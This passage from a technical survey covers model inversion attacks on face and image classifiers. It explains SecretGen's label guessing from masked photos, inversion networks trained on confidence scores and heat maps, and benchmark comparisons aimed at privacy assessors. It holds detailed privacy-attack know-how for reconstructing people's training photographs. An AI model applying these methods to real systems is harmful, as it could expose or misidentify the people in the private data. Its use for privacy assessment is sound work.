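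*Unstoppable Attack* uses a diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the target label and once without, and amplifies the difference that the label makes. The attacker then distorts the finished images at random and keeps those that the target model still assigns to the target class. On FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 actors, the attack reached 56.13% accuracy using public data that showed none of them. In a separate test, increasing the label's influence from 1 to 8 on the method's scale raised accuracy from about 34% to 58% but made the images less realistic.

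### Which attack to use in 2026

The typical white-box attack in 2026 is still a GMI-style search for a given class, according to Liu and Zhu and to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

Scores from the original papers are hard to compare because the target models and public data differ. *MIBench* tested the main attacks under one set-up, with FFHQ as public data and FaceScrub as private data. The last column shows the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of reconstructions with real private photographs. Lower values mean the two sets are more alike.

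| Attack | Access | Accuracy at 64 × 64 | Accuracy at 224 × 224 | FID at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | White-box | 15.3% | 7.3% | 119.8 |
| KED-MI | White-box | 40.4% | 25.2% | 124.5 |
| PLG-MI | White-box | 99.8% | 92.6% | 117.9 |
| PPA | White-box | 84.4% | 91.3% | 46.2 |
| IF-GMI | White-box | 79.7% | 81.5% | 47.6 |
| Mirror | Confidences | 52.6% | 61.1% | 92.4 |
| BREP-MI | Predicted class | 35.4% | 34.2% | 105.5 |
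| LOKT | Predicted class | 83.4% | 32.8% | 127.7 |

GMI is too weak to serve as the only reference today. An assessor who ran only GMI on the larger images would see 7% accuracy and might conclude that the model leaks little, even though PLG-MI and PPA both exceed 90%. GMI's weakness also affects how to interpret SecretGen's results, because GMI was its label-informed comparison.

For small images, PLG-MI is the natural choice. For larger ones, PLG-MI and PPA are nearly level on accuracy, but PPA's images are much more realistic, and the attacker can reuse its generator on other face classifiers. *MIBench* doesn't include PPDG-MI. In *Confidently Wrong*, from November 2026, PPDG-MI beat PPA on all four undefended classifiers:

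| Private data and classifier | PPA | PPDG-MI |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 90.1% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 65.1% | 70.6% |

For a face classifier with white-box access, a reasonable plan is to run PPA first and then PPDG-MI as the stronger test. PPA needs no new generator, and its results can be compared with many published ones. If the classifier takes small images, PLG-MI should replace these attacks or run alongside them. The reference score is the highest attack accuracy that any of them reaches, though attack accuracy may not reflect a real likeness. Defended models should also be tested with attacks adapted to the defence, the subject of *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026).

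If the real attacker can only query the model, the reference attack should have the same limit. *MIBench*'s results suggest LOKT for small images and Mirror, which replaces gradients with an evolutionary search, for larger ones. On small images, LOKT beat Mirror by about 31 points even though it uses only the predicted class, while Mirror uses the confidences. Mirror's lower score must reflect a weakness of the attack, because an attacker who has the confidences can also read off the predicted class and run LOKT.

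Low scores can have technical causes too. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) stresses that these attacks depend on the quality of the generator and on how well it matches the private data, so a poor result with a face generator is little evidence of how well an X-ray classifier resists attack. Liu and Zhu found that the original PLG-MI attack could not obtain usable gradients from palm-image classifiers whose numbers had been rounded to eight-bit integers. Rounding makes the output change in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Before treating such a failure as protection, the assessor should check that gradients reach the latent vector, and if they don't, can use an attack that needs only the model's outputs.

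All the scores in the last two tables are for class-level recovery, so they are not a fair comparison for an attack on a masked record. The visible part of the record can raise the score by itself, as it did for inpainting in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A label-uninformed attack that starts with a masked photograph could therefore appear to need no label only because the visible part gave it extra information.

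For masked records, the assessor therefore needs a second reference attack that is given the true label but otherwise uses the same masked photographs, public data, generator and level of access as the label-uninformed attack. The assessor can adapt GMI's completion method for this, updating it with a better generator or PLG-MI's loss. Running the same method without the identity loss gives the inpainting baseline. The assessor can then score the label-uninformed attack against both, with only the attacker's knowledge of the class changing between runs.

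## Inferring the label from a masked record and reconstructing the rest

SecretGen, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2022, starts with a masked photograph of somebody in the private data and no indication of who it is. It keeps most of GMI's completion method and adds a way of guessing the label. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a generator on public faces to fill in masked photographs.
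2. Fill in the private photograph many times at random, and use the target model's confidences in the results to choose a pseudo-label.
3. Make a second batch of random completions and keep the one that the target model assigns to the pseudo-label most confidently.
4. Refine that completion with GMI's search, using the pseudo-label in place of the true label.

Yuan and colleagues focused mainly on classifiers that developers post online for others to adapt. Anyone who downloads one has white-box access, but a reduced form of the attack also works on a service that returns only confidence scores.

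### Training a generator to fill the hole

The attacker masks public photographs in the same way as the private one and trains a generator on the masked and original versions. The generator learns to turn a masked photograph $x_{ns}$ and a latent vector $z$ into a full image, $G(z, x_{ns})$. The visible part controls the hair, the shoulders and the wall, and the latent vector controls which face appears.

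Training uses the same losses as GMI, with a weight of 0.5 on the diversity loss. Diversity matters more here than in GMI because the next step depends on filling the same masked region with many different faces. If every latent vector produced nearly the same face, 200 completions would provide little more information than one.

The diversity loss normally compares images using the target model's features. An attacker with black-box access can't read those, so Yuan and colleagues instead use features from a face-recognition network trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a large public collection of celebrity photographs. After training the generator, the attacker freezes it and can reuse it for every private photograph with the same kind of mask.

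### Guessing whose photograph it is

To choose a pseudo-label, the attacker draws $n$ random latent vectors and makes $n$ completions of the private photograph. For each completion, the attacker also makes $m$ cut-out versions, each with a different square patch blanked out. The target model then classifies all of these images, and the attacker averages its confidence in each class:

$$M(c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{1}{m+1} \sum_{j=0}^{m} F_c\big(t_j(G(z_i, x_{ns}))\big)\right], \qquad \hat c = \arg\max_c M(c)$$

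Here $t_0$ leaves the completion unchanged and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the cut-outs. The class with the highest average, $\hat c$, becomes the pseudo-label. Yuan and colleagues use $n = 200$ and $m = 16$. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, so the patches form a four-by-four grid of squares 16 pixels wide. Some patches cover part of the generated face and others part of the real background.

Without the cut-outs, the score is an estimate of a quantity from the discussion of trying every class. The generator produces faces that are plausible given the visible part, so averaging over them approximates

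$$p_f(c \mid x_{ns}) = E_{x_s \sim p(x_s \mid x_{ns})}\left[p_f(c \mid x_s, x_{ns})\right]$$

This is the model's probability of person $c$ given only the visible part. An attacker needs a good estimate of it to do better than inpainting.

Two hundred completions with wrong faces can help to find the right person. In each completion, the model assigns some confidence to whichever private person the invented face happens to resemble, and over 200 faces these chance resemblances spread across many classes. The brick wall is the same in all 200 pictures, so if the model associates it with person 417, it raises the confidence in 417 every time.

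The cut-outs can change the winner. Take a model with three classes, two completions and one cut-out of each:

| Image | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Completion B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Completion A with a patch cut out | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Completion B with a patch cut out | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Average of the two completions** | **0.55** | 0.35 | 0.10 |
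| **Average of all four images** | 0.375 | **0.50** | 0.125 |

The attacker would choose class 1 without the cut-outs, by 0.55 to 0.35, but class 2 with them, by 0.5 to 0.375. The confidence in class 1 depended on something in the missing patch, perhaps a generated eyebrow that looks like person 1's, while the support for class 2 came from the rest of the picture. Class 2 is the better guess if the rest of the picture is more reliable than the patch, but the attacker can't confirm that class 2 is right from the scores alone.

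In this example the cut-outs make up half of the average. The published attack uses $m = 16$, so they make up 16/17 of it, or 94%, and the choice of label depends almost entirely on these damaged pictures. If all 16 cut-outs of each completion scored like the one in the table, class 2 would win by 0.63 to 0.22.

### Why a background can give somebody away

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons to expect the true label to score highest. The first is that training links a person's identity to the non-sensitive part of the photograph. A face classifier should ignore the background, but ordinary training doesn't force it to. If a wall appears in only one person's photographs, the classifier can reduce its training error by using the wall to identify that person.

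Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, analysed an extreme version of this, in which the background is noise unrelated to the label. They took a training image, kept its background, replaced the object with an unrelated one, and asked whether the trained model's output still correlated with the original label. A SecretGen completion similarly combines a real background with somebody else's face.

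They study regression models that apply a linear fit to fixed non-linear features of the image. For these models, the output on the altered image $\tilde x$ is approximately

$$f(\tilde x) \approx f_{-1}(\tilde x) + \gamma\,\big(y - f_{-1}(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the original training image, $y$ its label as a number, and $f_{-1}$ the model that the same training would have produced without this image. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how alike $x$ and $\tilde x$ are in the model's features. Suppose the label is 1 and the model trained without the image would have given it 0.2, an error of 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.3$, training on the image raises the output for its background by $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$, towards the right label.

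By this formula, the photographs most at risk are those the model would have misclassified without training on them, such as an unusual picture of person 417. The risk also grows with the background's share of the image, because $\gamma$ grows with that share. Bombari and Mondelli checked the theory on neural networks by adding a frame of noise to handwritten digits and small photographs, training on the result, and then submitting the frame with the picture blacked out. As the training set grew, the networks classified new pictures more accurately and gave the correct label less often from the frame alone.

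An attacker can infer more from real photographs than from noise. A classifier in Yuan and colleagues' experiments was trained on about 25 photographs of each person. If ten of them showed the same haircut or garden, the classifier could learn to associate it with that person without memorising any single picture.

The other reason is that Yuan and colleagues expect a completion close to a training photograph to keep a high confidence in the correct class even when a patch is cut out. They base this on *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), which studies how an attacker can work out whether a given record was in the training set. The attacker sees only predicted classes, so they shift the record slightly, rotate it or add noise, and check whether the prediction stays correct. Training records tend to withstand more alteration than other records.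 An attack that measured how far a record could change before the prediction flipped did at least as well as a standard attack that used confidences.

This supports SecretGen's cut-outs only indirectly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues assume that the attacker has the complete record and its true label, since they count any record the model misclassifies as a non-member. SecretGen's attacker has neither, and an image completed with a generated face comes close to a training record only when the generator happens to produce roughly the right face. How much the cut-outs help therefore has to be measured experimentally.

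### Turning the guess into a picture

Once the attacker has a pseudo-label, they draw another 200 latent vectors, fill in the photograph with each, and discard every completion whose top class is not the pseudo-label. They keep the remaining completion with the highest confidence. If none remains, they use a random latent vector.

The attacker may fall back to a random face even when the pseudo-label is right. In the three-class example, class 2 becomes the pseudo-label only because of the cut-outs, while class 1 ranks first in both intact completions. This step checks only intact completions, so if the second batch resembled the first, the attacker would discard every completion and start from a random face. They could avoid this by keeping the completion with the highest confidence in class 2, even if another class ranks first. Here that is completion B, with 0.4.

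With white-box access, the attacker then runs 1,500 steps of GMI's gradient search from the chosen starting point. The losses and their weights are the same as in GMI, but the pseudo-label $\hat c$ replaces the true label. An attacker who knows the true label can skip the prediction step and use that label in both the selection and the search, so SecretGen can be compared with a label-informed version of itself.

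With black-box access, the attacker can't compute the gradient of the identity loss, so they drop that loss. The final search then minimises only the realism loss, which makes the picture more realistic without regard to whose face it shows.

| Part of the attack | White-box access | Black-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity loss for the generator | Features from the target model | Features from a public face-recognition network |
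| Choosing the pseudo-label | Confidences from the target model | The same |
| Selecting the starting point | Confidences from the target model | The same |
| Final search | Realism loss and identity loss | Realism loss only |

Under black-box access, the target model therefore affects the picture only through the pseudo-label and the starting point. Yuan and colleagues argue that the selection step already minimises the identity loss, since it picks the completion with the highest confidence. But the best of 200 random faces is much weaker than what a gradient search could reach, and the final search may move away from it, because no term in the loss keeps the face close to the pseudo-label. When the selection step falls back on a random vector, the black-box attack amounts to plain inpainting.

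An attacker could strengthen the published black-box attack by continuing to query the target model during the final search and stopping if confidence in the pseudo-label drops, or by using an evolutionary search in place of the missing gradients, as Mirror does. An assessor should therefore treat the published results as a low estimate of what such an attacker could do.

The black-box attacker here still sees the model's confidences, which the formula averages. An attacker who gets only predicted classes could count how many of the 3,400 images the model assigns to each person and choose the most frequent. Choquette-Choo and colleagues' results make this plausible, because they used the stability of a predicted class as a stand-in for its confidence. But counting would miss weaker signals. If the wall raised the confidence in 417 from 0.001 to 0.2 in every picture, but 417 was never the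 predicted class, only averaging would reveal the change.

### What the cut-outs contribute

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of altering the completions: cutting out patches, flipping the image horizontally, converting it to greyscale, and changing its brightness, contrast and saturation. They measured how often the predictor predicted the true label for 3,200 private photographs. Cutting out patches worked best, while the other changes did worse than leaving the completions unaltered.

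They describe the unsuccessful changes as more aggressive, which fits the first of their two reasons. Turning a picture grey removes the colour of both the wall and the hair, and flipping it moves the wall to the other side. A cut-out changes only a sixteenth of the picture, so most of the clues remain in every version.

Better label prediction is useful only if it leads to better pictures, so the next table shows the accuracy of the complete white-box attack on the same 3,200 photographs, with and without cut-outs. As in GMI's experiments, one mask covers the centre of the face and the other is T-shaped.

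| Classifier | Mask | Without cut-outs | With cut-outs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Centre | 58.4% | 59.9% | +1.5 points |
| VGG16 | T-shaped | 31.9% | 32.8% | +0.9 points |
| ResNet152 | Centre | 59.4% | 59.2% | −0.2 points |
| ResNet152 | T-shaped | 33.7% | 33.8% | +0.1 points |
| face.evoLVe | Centre | 52.8% | 55.0% | +2.2 points |
| face.evoLVe | T-shaped | 25.6% | 27.3% | +1.7 points |

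The cut-outs helped on VGG16 and face.evoLVe and made no difference on ResNet152. The largest gain was 2.2 points, or about 70 of 3,200 photographs. An accuracy near 55% on a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the smaller differences could be chance. Both versions were tested on the same photographs, though, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that standard error suggests.

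Most of SecretGen's success must therefore come from averaging over many completions, the search that follows, or the visible part itself. The cut-outs are a refinement, so an assessor who finds that they add nothing on a particular classifier has not necessarily implemented them incorrectly.

Increasing the number of cut-outs, $m$, makes each one smaller, which reduces the predictor's loss of accuracy but requires more evaluations. With $m = 4$, each cut-out removes a quarter of the picture, and the predictor becomes less accurate. The best value differed between architectures, and an attacker without the true labels can't determine which is best for the target, so Yuan and colleagues used 16 for all of them. An assessor has the labels and could tune $m$, but would then be simulating a better-informed attacker than intended.

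### What the attack costs

With 200 completions and 16 cut-outs of each, the predictor evaluates the target model $200 \times 17 = 3{,}400$ times per photograph. The selection step adds 200 evaluations, which brings a black-box attacker's total to 3,600. A white-box attacker also runs the 1,500-step search, which raises the total to 5,100 and requires a gradient at each step.

The obvious alternative, running a 1,500-step search for each of the 1,000 classes, takes 1.5 million steps, each with its own gradient. The predictor uses about 440 times fewer evaluations, and the whole white-box attack about 290 times fewer.

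Yuan and colleagues timed the predictor against VGG16 on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018:

| Cut-outs per completion ($m$) | Patch width in pixels | Model evaluations | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1,000 | 18.6 |
| 9 | about 21 | 2,000 | 26.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 3,400 | 38.2 |
| 25 | about 13 | 5,200 | 53.5 |
| 36 | about 11 | 7,400 | 72.9 |

At 38 seconds each, guessing the labels of all 25,000 private photographs would take about 11 days on one such card. Guessing the label of a single photograph is so quick that an assessor shouldn't count on computing time to deter anyone.

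Each extra cut-out adds about 1.7 seconds per photograph. Extrapolating from the table gives a running time of roughly 12 seconds with no cut-outs, so at the standard setting the cut-outs take up about two thirds of the predictor's 38 seconds and add at most 2.2 points. Yuan and colleagues found that the attack also improves with more completions. In the same 38 seconds, an attacker could classify around 600 intact completions instead of 200 with cut-outs, which may work better on a classifier like ResNet152.

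### When the guess is wrong

Suppose the photograph shows person 417 but the predictor outputs 88. The final search then proceeds as it would in a label-informed attack on 88. It changes the face to raise the confidence in 88, even if the starting face resembled 417, because raising that confidence from 0.05 to 0.95 lowers the weighted identity loss from 300 to 5. The result has 417's hair and shoulders and a face something like 88's.

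A wrong label can leave the attacker worse off than having no label. Inpainting alone sometimes produces the right person, especially when the mask leaves the mouth visible, but an identity loss for the wrong person undoes that. Yuan and colleagues say this is why SecretGen without the true label does worse than GMI with it in one of their comparisons.

A made-up example shows how good the guesses have to be. Say that inpainting produces the right face for 20% of photographs, that the search succeeds for 60% when the label is right, and that it succeeds for 2% when the label is wrong. If the predictor is right with probability $q$, the attack beats inpainting only when

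$$0.60\,q + 0.02\,(1 - q) > 0.20$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 31%. With a less accurate predictor, the attacker should leave out the identity loss and settle for inpainting. The threshold depends on the mask, since inpainting is harder to beat when more of the face is visible.

The predictor's accuracy also varies between classifiers, and was much lower on face.evoLVe than on VGG16 or ResNet152. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting. The lower accuracy explains why face.evoLVe could leak comparatively little to an attacker without the label, even though it leaked the most to an attacker who had it.

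As in the search over every class, the attacker can get a realistic picture and a high final confidence but still have the wrong person. An attacker trying to identify a protester could therefore accuse someone who wasn't at the protest.

The scores from before the search are more informative. The guess deserves some trust if $M(417)$ is 0.40 and no other class exceeds 0.02, but very little if the top two classes score 0.040 and 0.038. SecretGen picks the highest class in both cases. A more careful attacker would use the pseudo-label only when the lead is large and inpaint the other photographs without it. An assessor should therefore record the scores for each photograph and report accuracy separately for the most confident guesses, since average accuracy can be modest even when the model exposes a small group of people almost every time.

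### Later work on partly seen records

Later research addresses parts of SecretGen's task, usually for a different kind of model or a different goal. In *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has part of a record and wants to know whether the training set contains that part. The attacker keeps the known part fixed, adjusts the missing part to minimise the target model's loss, and checks whether the completed record looks like normal data. It tends to look more normal when the known part came from the training set. With 40% of each image missing, the attack scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

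That attack's loss requires a label, so Wang and colleagues don't remove SecretGen's original difficulty. An attacker could run their method once per candidate label and keep the label with the most natural completion, but a signal that barely beats guessing on a yes-or-no question is unlikely to identify the right person among 1,000.

*Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (2024) uses no labels because its target, a face-recognition network, outputs only features, not classes. The attacker generates faces and uses a membership classifier to keep the ones that look most like training data. This can recover people from the training set, but the attacker can't use it to target the person in a given photograph.

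SecretGen's predictor most closely resembles a test by Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*. They study self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels by giving similar features to different crops of the same picture. They take a crop of a training image that shows only background, such as a patch of water, and try to name the object in the rest of the image. To do this, they compute the model's features for the crop, find the labelled public images with the most similar features, and choose the label by a vote among those images. A separate generator turns the average of those images' features into a picture. In one case, a patch of water produced a black swan much like the one in the original image.

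Water often appears with waterbirds, so inferring the correct label from a crop of water does not necessarily show that the model memorised the image. Meehan and colleagues therefore train a second model in the same way on different images and give it the same crop. If both models lead to the right label, the crop and the label are linked by an ordinary correlation. If only the model trained on the image does, it has probably memorised the image. With VICReg, a common self-supervised method, more than 15% of training images were classed as memorised after 1,000 passes through the data. The reverse case, in which only the second model led to the right label, stayed under 5%, which roughly indicates how many of the images classed as memorised could be due to chance.

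Among the 1% of images whose neighbours agreed most strongly, the inferred label was right nearly 95% of the time. This is the best evidence that an attacker who sees only part of a record can tell which guesses to trust, as SecretGen's attacker would need to.

The result does not transfer directly to a face classifier. When Meehan and colleagues tested an ordinary supervised classifier, the gap between the two models was much smaller. Their attacker also needs labelled public images of every class, which are easy to get for swans and dams, but for person 417 the attacker would already need other photographs of that person.

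Their use of a second model is easier to carry over. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second model with a classifier that takes less computation. The classifier is trained on images outside the test to predict the object directly from the background crop. An image counts as memorised if the target model's features lead to the right object and the classifier does not. The overall results were close to those of the two-model test, and the classifier test also works on models that other people have already released. Those models memorised less than similar ones trained on a smaller part of the data.

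*Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* (2025) uses a comparable correction for models that process both images and text. The attacker hides an object in an image and asks the model to name it, then has a language model judge from a written description alone how easily the answer could be guessed from general knowledge. According to the paper, when a face's eyes are masked, the surrounding area may be enough to identify the person without any memory of the picture.

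An assessor can add the same kind of control to SecretGen by training a second classifier on other photographs of the same 1,000 people, leaving out the records under test, and running the label predictor against both classifiers. If the predictor returns label 417 only with the target model, that model has probably memorised the photograph. If it returns 417 with both, it is relying on something that recurs in that person's pictures, such as a haircut or a garden. In either case the target model leaks information to an attacker who has no photographs of person 417, but deleting the tested photograph from the training set would remove only the first kind of leak.

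## Reconstructing a record from what the model outputs for it

SecretGen's attacker has part of a photograph and has to guess who is in it. Another attacker may have no part of the photograph but know the target model's output for it, perhaps from an online post or a break-in at the server that stores the scores. This attacker doesn't know the true label either, but the output can reveal details of the photograph that the label can't.

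### How an inversion network works

Yang and colleagues build and use their inversion network in four steps, all of which work with black-box access:

1. Collect public pictures and submit each one to the target model.
2. Store each picture with the confidences that the model returns for it.
3. Train the inversion network to turn the confidences back into the picture.
4. Give the trained network the confidences observed for the unknown record.

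Training minimises

$$E_a\left[\|I(F(a)) - a\|^2\right]$$

where $a$ is a public picture, $F(a)$ the target model's confidences for it and $I$ the inversion network. A trained inversion network is fast. Yang and colleagues cite about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for a gradient search over pixels.

Softmax squeezes most of the raw scores into confidences close to zero. Confidences of 0.0001 and 0.00001 are almost identical as inputs to a network, although the raw scores behind them differ by 2.3. Yang and colleagues therefore feed the network $\log F(x) + c$, which restores the raw scores up to a constant.

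An attacker with white-box access could instead search for an image whose output matches the observed one, which Zhou and colleagues call the optimisation-based approach. GMI's search needs only a small change for this. If $f_j$ is the observed confidence in class $j$, the attacker replaces the identity loss with

$$-\sum_j f_j \log F_j(G(z))$$

where $G(z)$ is again the generator's image. If the attacker sets $f_c = 1$ and every other $f_j = 0$, this becomes GMI's identity loss again. The label-informed search is thus the special case in which the attacker knows only the class and puts all the confidence on it.

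### Why confidences can reveal more than the true label

Every photograph of person 417 has the same true label, but the model returns different confidences for each one. For a clear frontal photograph, it might return 0.93 for person 417 and 0.001 for person 305. For a photograph of 417 in sunglasses, it might return 0.61 and 0.22, perhaps because person 305 wore sunglasses in most of their training photographs. If public pictures of people in sunglasses also score highly for 305, the inversion network can learn to associate that score with sunglasses and add them to the reconstruction.

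Ye and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the highest score carries the general features of the class and the remaining scores carry the details of the image. Yang and colleagues tested this by attacking classifiers of 10, 50, 100 and 530 people. Judging by eye, they found that the reconstructions came closer to the original photograph as the number of classes grew. With few classes, the network produced a generic face of the right person.

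The attacker can still use the model's output when the model misclassifies the photograph, because the inversion network uses the whole list of confidences. The network may even reconstruct the face of somebody who belongs to none of the classes. The attacker trains it entirely on people outside those classes, so it learns to rebuild a face from its resemblance to each of the 1,000 private people. A label-informed attack can't target such a person because they have no corresponding class.

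Some outputs contain little more than the predicted class. A classifier with two classes returns only one independent number because its confidences add up to 1. A service that rounds to two decimals may return 1.00 for one person and 0.00 for everyone else. Overfitted classifiers assign especially high confidence to their training photographs, so rounding could hide more about these private photographs than about new ones that users submit.

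### Which public data the attacker needs

Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on FaceScrub photographs of 530 people, then trained inversion networks on public data of three degrees of similarity:

- other FaceScrub photographs of the same people
- CelebA photographs of 9,881 other people
- CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

The closer the public data were to the private data, the better the reconstructions looked. The CelebA network still reproduced faces of people it had never been shown, while the CIFAR-10 network did poorly. In a similar test with handwritten digits, the network rebuilt the classifier's five digits fairly accurately, even though the attacker's data contained none of them. GMI had failed in a comparable set-up, producing a 6 when the attacker wanted a 0. The inversion network has an advantage there because it receives a real input's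 scores for all the classes.

More varied public data can help even an attacker who has the private data. Yang and colleagues consider a dishonest developer who trains a classifier, sells it, and then tries to reconstruct customers' pictures from the classifier's scores. When the developer trained the inversion network only on the classifier's own FaceScrub training data, the average reconstruction loss on new photographs was 0.1072. Adding CelebA cut it to 0.0083. The classifier probably assigns such high confidence to its predictions on its own training data that its outputs vary too little for the inversion network to learn much from them.

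The developer could also train the two networks together, so that the classifier learns to preserve details in its confidence scores. This reduced the loss to 0.0085 but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 76.8%. Adding public data worked as well without harming the classifier, so a customer can't rely on unusual behaviour to spot such an attack.

An attacker without suitable public pictures can generate them. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make pictures of each class from its name, and discards any that the target model assigns to another class. It then adds noisy copies, increasing the noise until the model's prediction changes, and removes outliers. It trains the inversion network on the resulting pictures and the target model's confidences for them.

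The baseline attacker used for comparison had the target model's training data and knew its architecture. Lower error is better, and accuracy here is the share of reconstructions that the target model classifies correctly.

| Private data | Error, generated data | Error, private training data | Accuracy, generated data | Accuracy, private training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.061 | 0.042 | 91.2% | 95.6% |
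| CIFAR-10 | 0.316 | 0.283 | 60.8% | 67.1% |
| Skin-cancer images | 0.174 | 0.168 | 78.1% | 79.6% |

Without the noisy copies, the CIFAR-10 error rose from 0.32 to 0.52. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, since the target model may assign the right label to an image that looks wrong to people. The skin-cancer classifier also has only two classes, so guessing would be right about half the time.

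This attacker has to know what the classes mean, because a generator needs a descriptive prompt such as "dog" rather than an identifier such as "person 417". For a face classifier, the attacker could still generate faces of many different strangers and use them as Yang and colleagues use CelebA in their experiments, though the 2025 paper doesn't test this.

### When the attacker sees only the highest scores

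Services with many classes often return only the top five or ten. Yang and colleagues write $\mathrm{trunc}_m$ for the operation that keeps the $m$ highest confidences and sets the rest to zero. For example,

$$\mathrm{trunc}_2(0.70,\ 0.02,\ 0.15,\ 0.05,\ 0.08) = (0.70,\ 0,\ 0.15,\ 0,\ 0)$$

An inversion network that has learned only from full lists handles such input badly, because it has never seen a list with most of the entries missing. The remedy is to truncate the public pictures' confidences in the same way before training:

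$$E_a\left[\|I(\mathrm{trunc}_m(F(a))) - a\|^2\right]$$

The network then learns to make the best of the $m$ scores that the attacker will actually have.

On the FaceScrub classifier, Yang and colleagues let the attacker see $m = 10$, 50, 100 or all 530 scores. Networks trained with truncation produced recognisable faces every time, while an ordinary inversion network produced meaningless images when $m$ was small. Details disappeared as $m$ fell. For one photograph taken from the side, the reconstruction showed the face from the front at $m = 10$ and $m = 50$, and from the side only at $m = 100$.

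At $m = 1$, the attack becomes class-level recovery. The network produced frontal faces for every person, although the private photographs varied in angle, expression and lighting. An assessor simulating a service that returns five scores should train with $m = 5$, because testing a network trained on the full list of scores on truncated output would make the service look safer than it is.

### Estimating the missing confidences from the label

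If the service returns only the predicted class, the attacker could set its confidence to 1 and all the others to 0, which is known as a one-hot list. Ye and colleagues' 2022 attack tries to do better by estimating how confident the model was. The attacker already has other pictures of the same class and uses them as follows:

1. Add random noise of strength $\sigma$ to these pictures and measure how often the target model misclassifies them. Call this error rate $\mu$.
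2. Convert the error rate into a typical distance from the model's decision boundary, the border at which its prediction changes.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate this class from others, and use the size of its weights, $\|w\|$, to convert the distance into a confidence.
4. Divide the remaining confidence equally among all the other classes.
5. Repeat with different subsets of the pictures, and train an inversion network on the resulting lists.

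For a linear classifier, noise of strength $\sigma$ causes an error rate of $\mu$ when the boundary is at distance

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In a linear classifier with a logistic output, the same distance corresponds to a confidence of

$$h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d\|w\|}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\|w\| = 3$, if noise makes the model misclassify 10% of the pictures, the distance is 0.64 and the estimated confidence is 0.87. At an error rate of 30%, the distance falls to 0.26 and the confidence to 0.69. If there are 526 classes and the top confidence is 0.87, each of the other 525 classes gets about 0.0002. A deep network's boundary isn't flat, so the distance is only approximate.

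Ye and colleagues compared four levels of information. The table gives the error between original and reconstructed images. Errors are comparable only within a column.

| What the attacker uses | Digits | FaceScrub | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the confidences | 0.841 | 0.179 | 0.301 | 0.383 |
| The highest confidence only | 0.872 | 0.219 | 0.358 | 0.432 |
| The predicted class, with estimated confidences | 0.873 | 0.221 | 0.362 | 0.435 |
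| The predicted class, as a one-hot list | 0.968 | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.502 |

With the estimates, the attacker does almost as well as one who sees the highest confidence. But the attacker measures the error rate on other pictures, so the estimate describes the class rather than the hidden record. The estimate's advantage over the one-hot list must come from better training of the inversion network, since both start from the same predicted class and pictures.

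For both methods that use only the predicted class, Ye and colleagues score the reconstructions by comparing them with randomly chosen pictures of that class, so the bottom two rows measure class-level recovery.

A full list of confidences doesn't always give a more useful picture. When the original photograph showed a face from the side, the network given all the confidences added strange patterns in reconstructing that view. The networks given less information produced a clearer general likeness. An attacker who wants to know what somebody looks like may prefer the clearer likeness, even if its pixel error is higher.

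None of the four methods worked well on CelebA or CIFAR-10. On CelebA they produced average faces that didn't reveal the person's identity or even gender. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the target model having only about 20 training photographs per person. On CIFAR-10, the confidences contained too little information about backgrounds such as sky and grass.

### Explanations of a prediction

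Some services also explain their predictions, for instance with a heat map showing which parts of a picture mattered most. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave an inversion network both the confidences and the heat map. One of its target models recognised emotions, while the attacker wanted to identify the person. The true label would help little here, because knowing that somebody looked happy hardly narrows down who it was.

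When the attacked model was an emotion classifier, adding heat maps to the confidences let a separate face classifier recognise the right person in the reconstructions up to 33 times as often. For a CelebA classifier that already identified people, the improvement was up to 2.4 times. The difference makes sense because the emotion classifier distinguished only a handful of emotions, so a 16-by-16 heat map added much more to its output, with 256 numbers that also show where things are in the image. The CelebA classifier already returned 1,000 confidences. Both figures are ratios, so they don't show how often the attacks succeeded.

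Zhao and colleagues also compared kinds of heat map. Maps based on gradients alone, which show how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, leaked less than Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contributed to the prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the image leaked the most because the resulting map contains a distorted copy of the image. Releasing a separate map for every class leaked more than releasing only the map for the predicted class.

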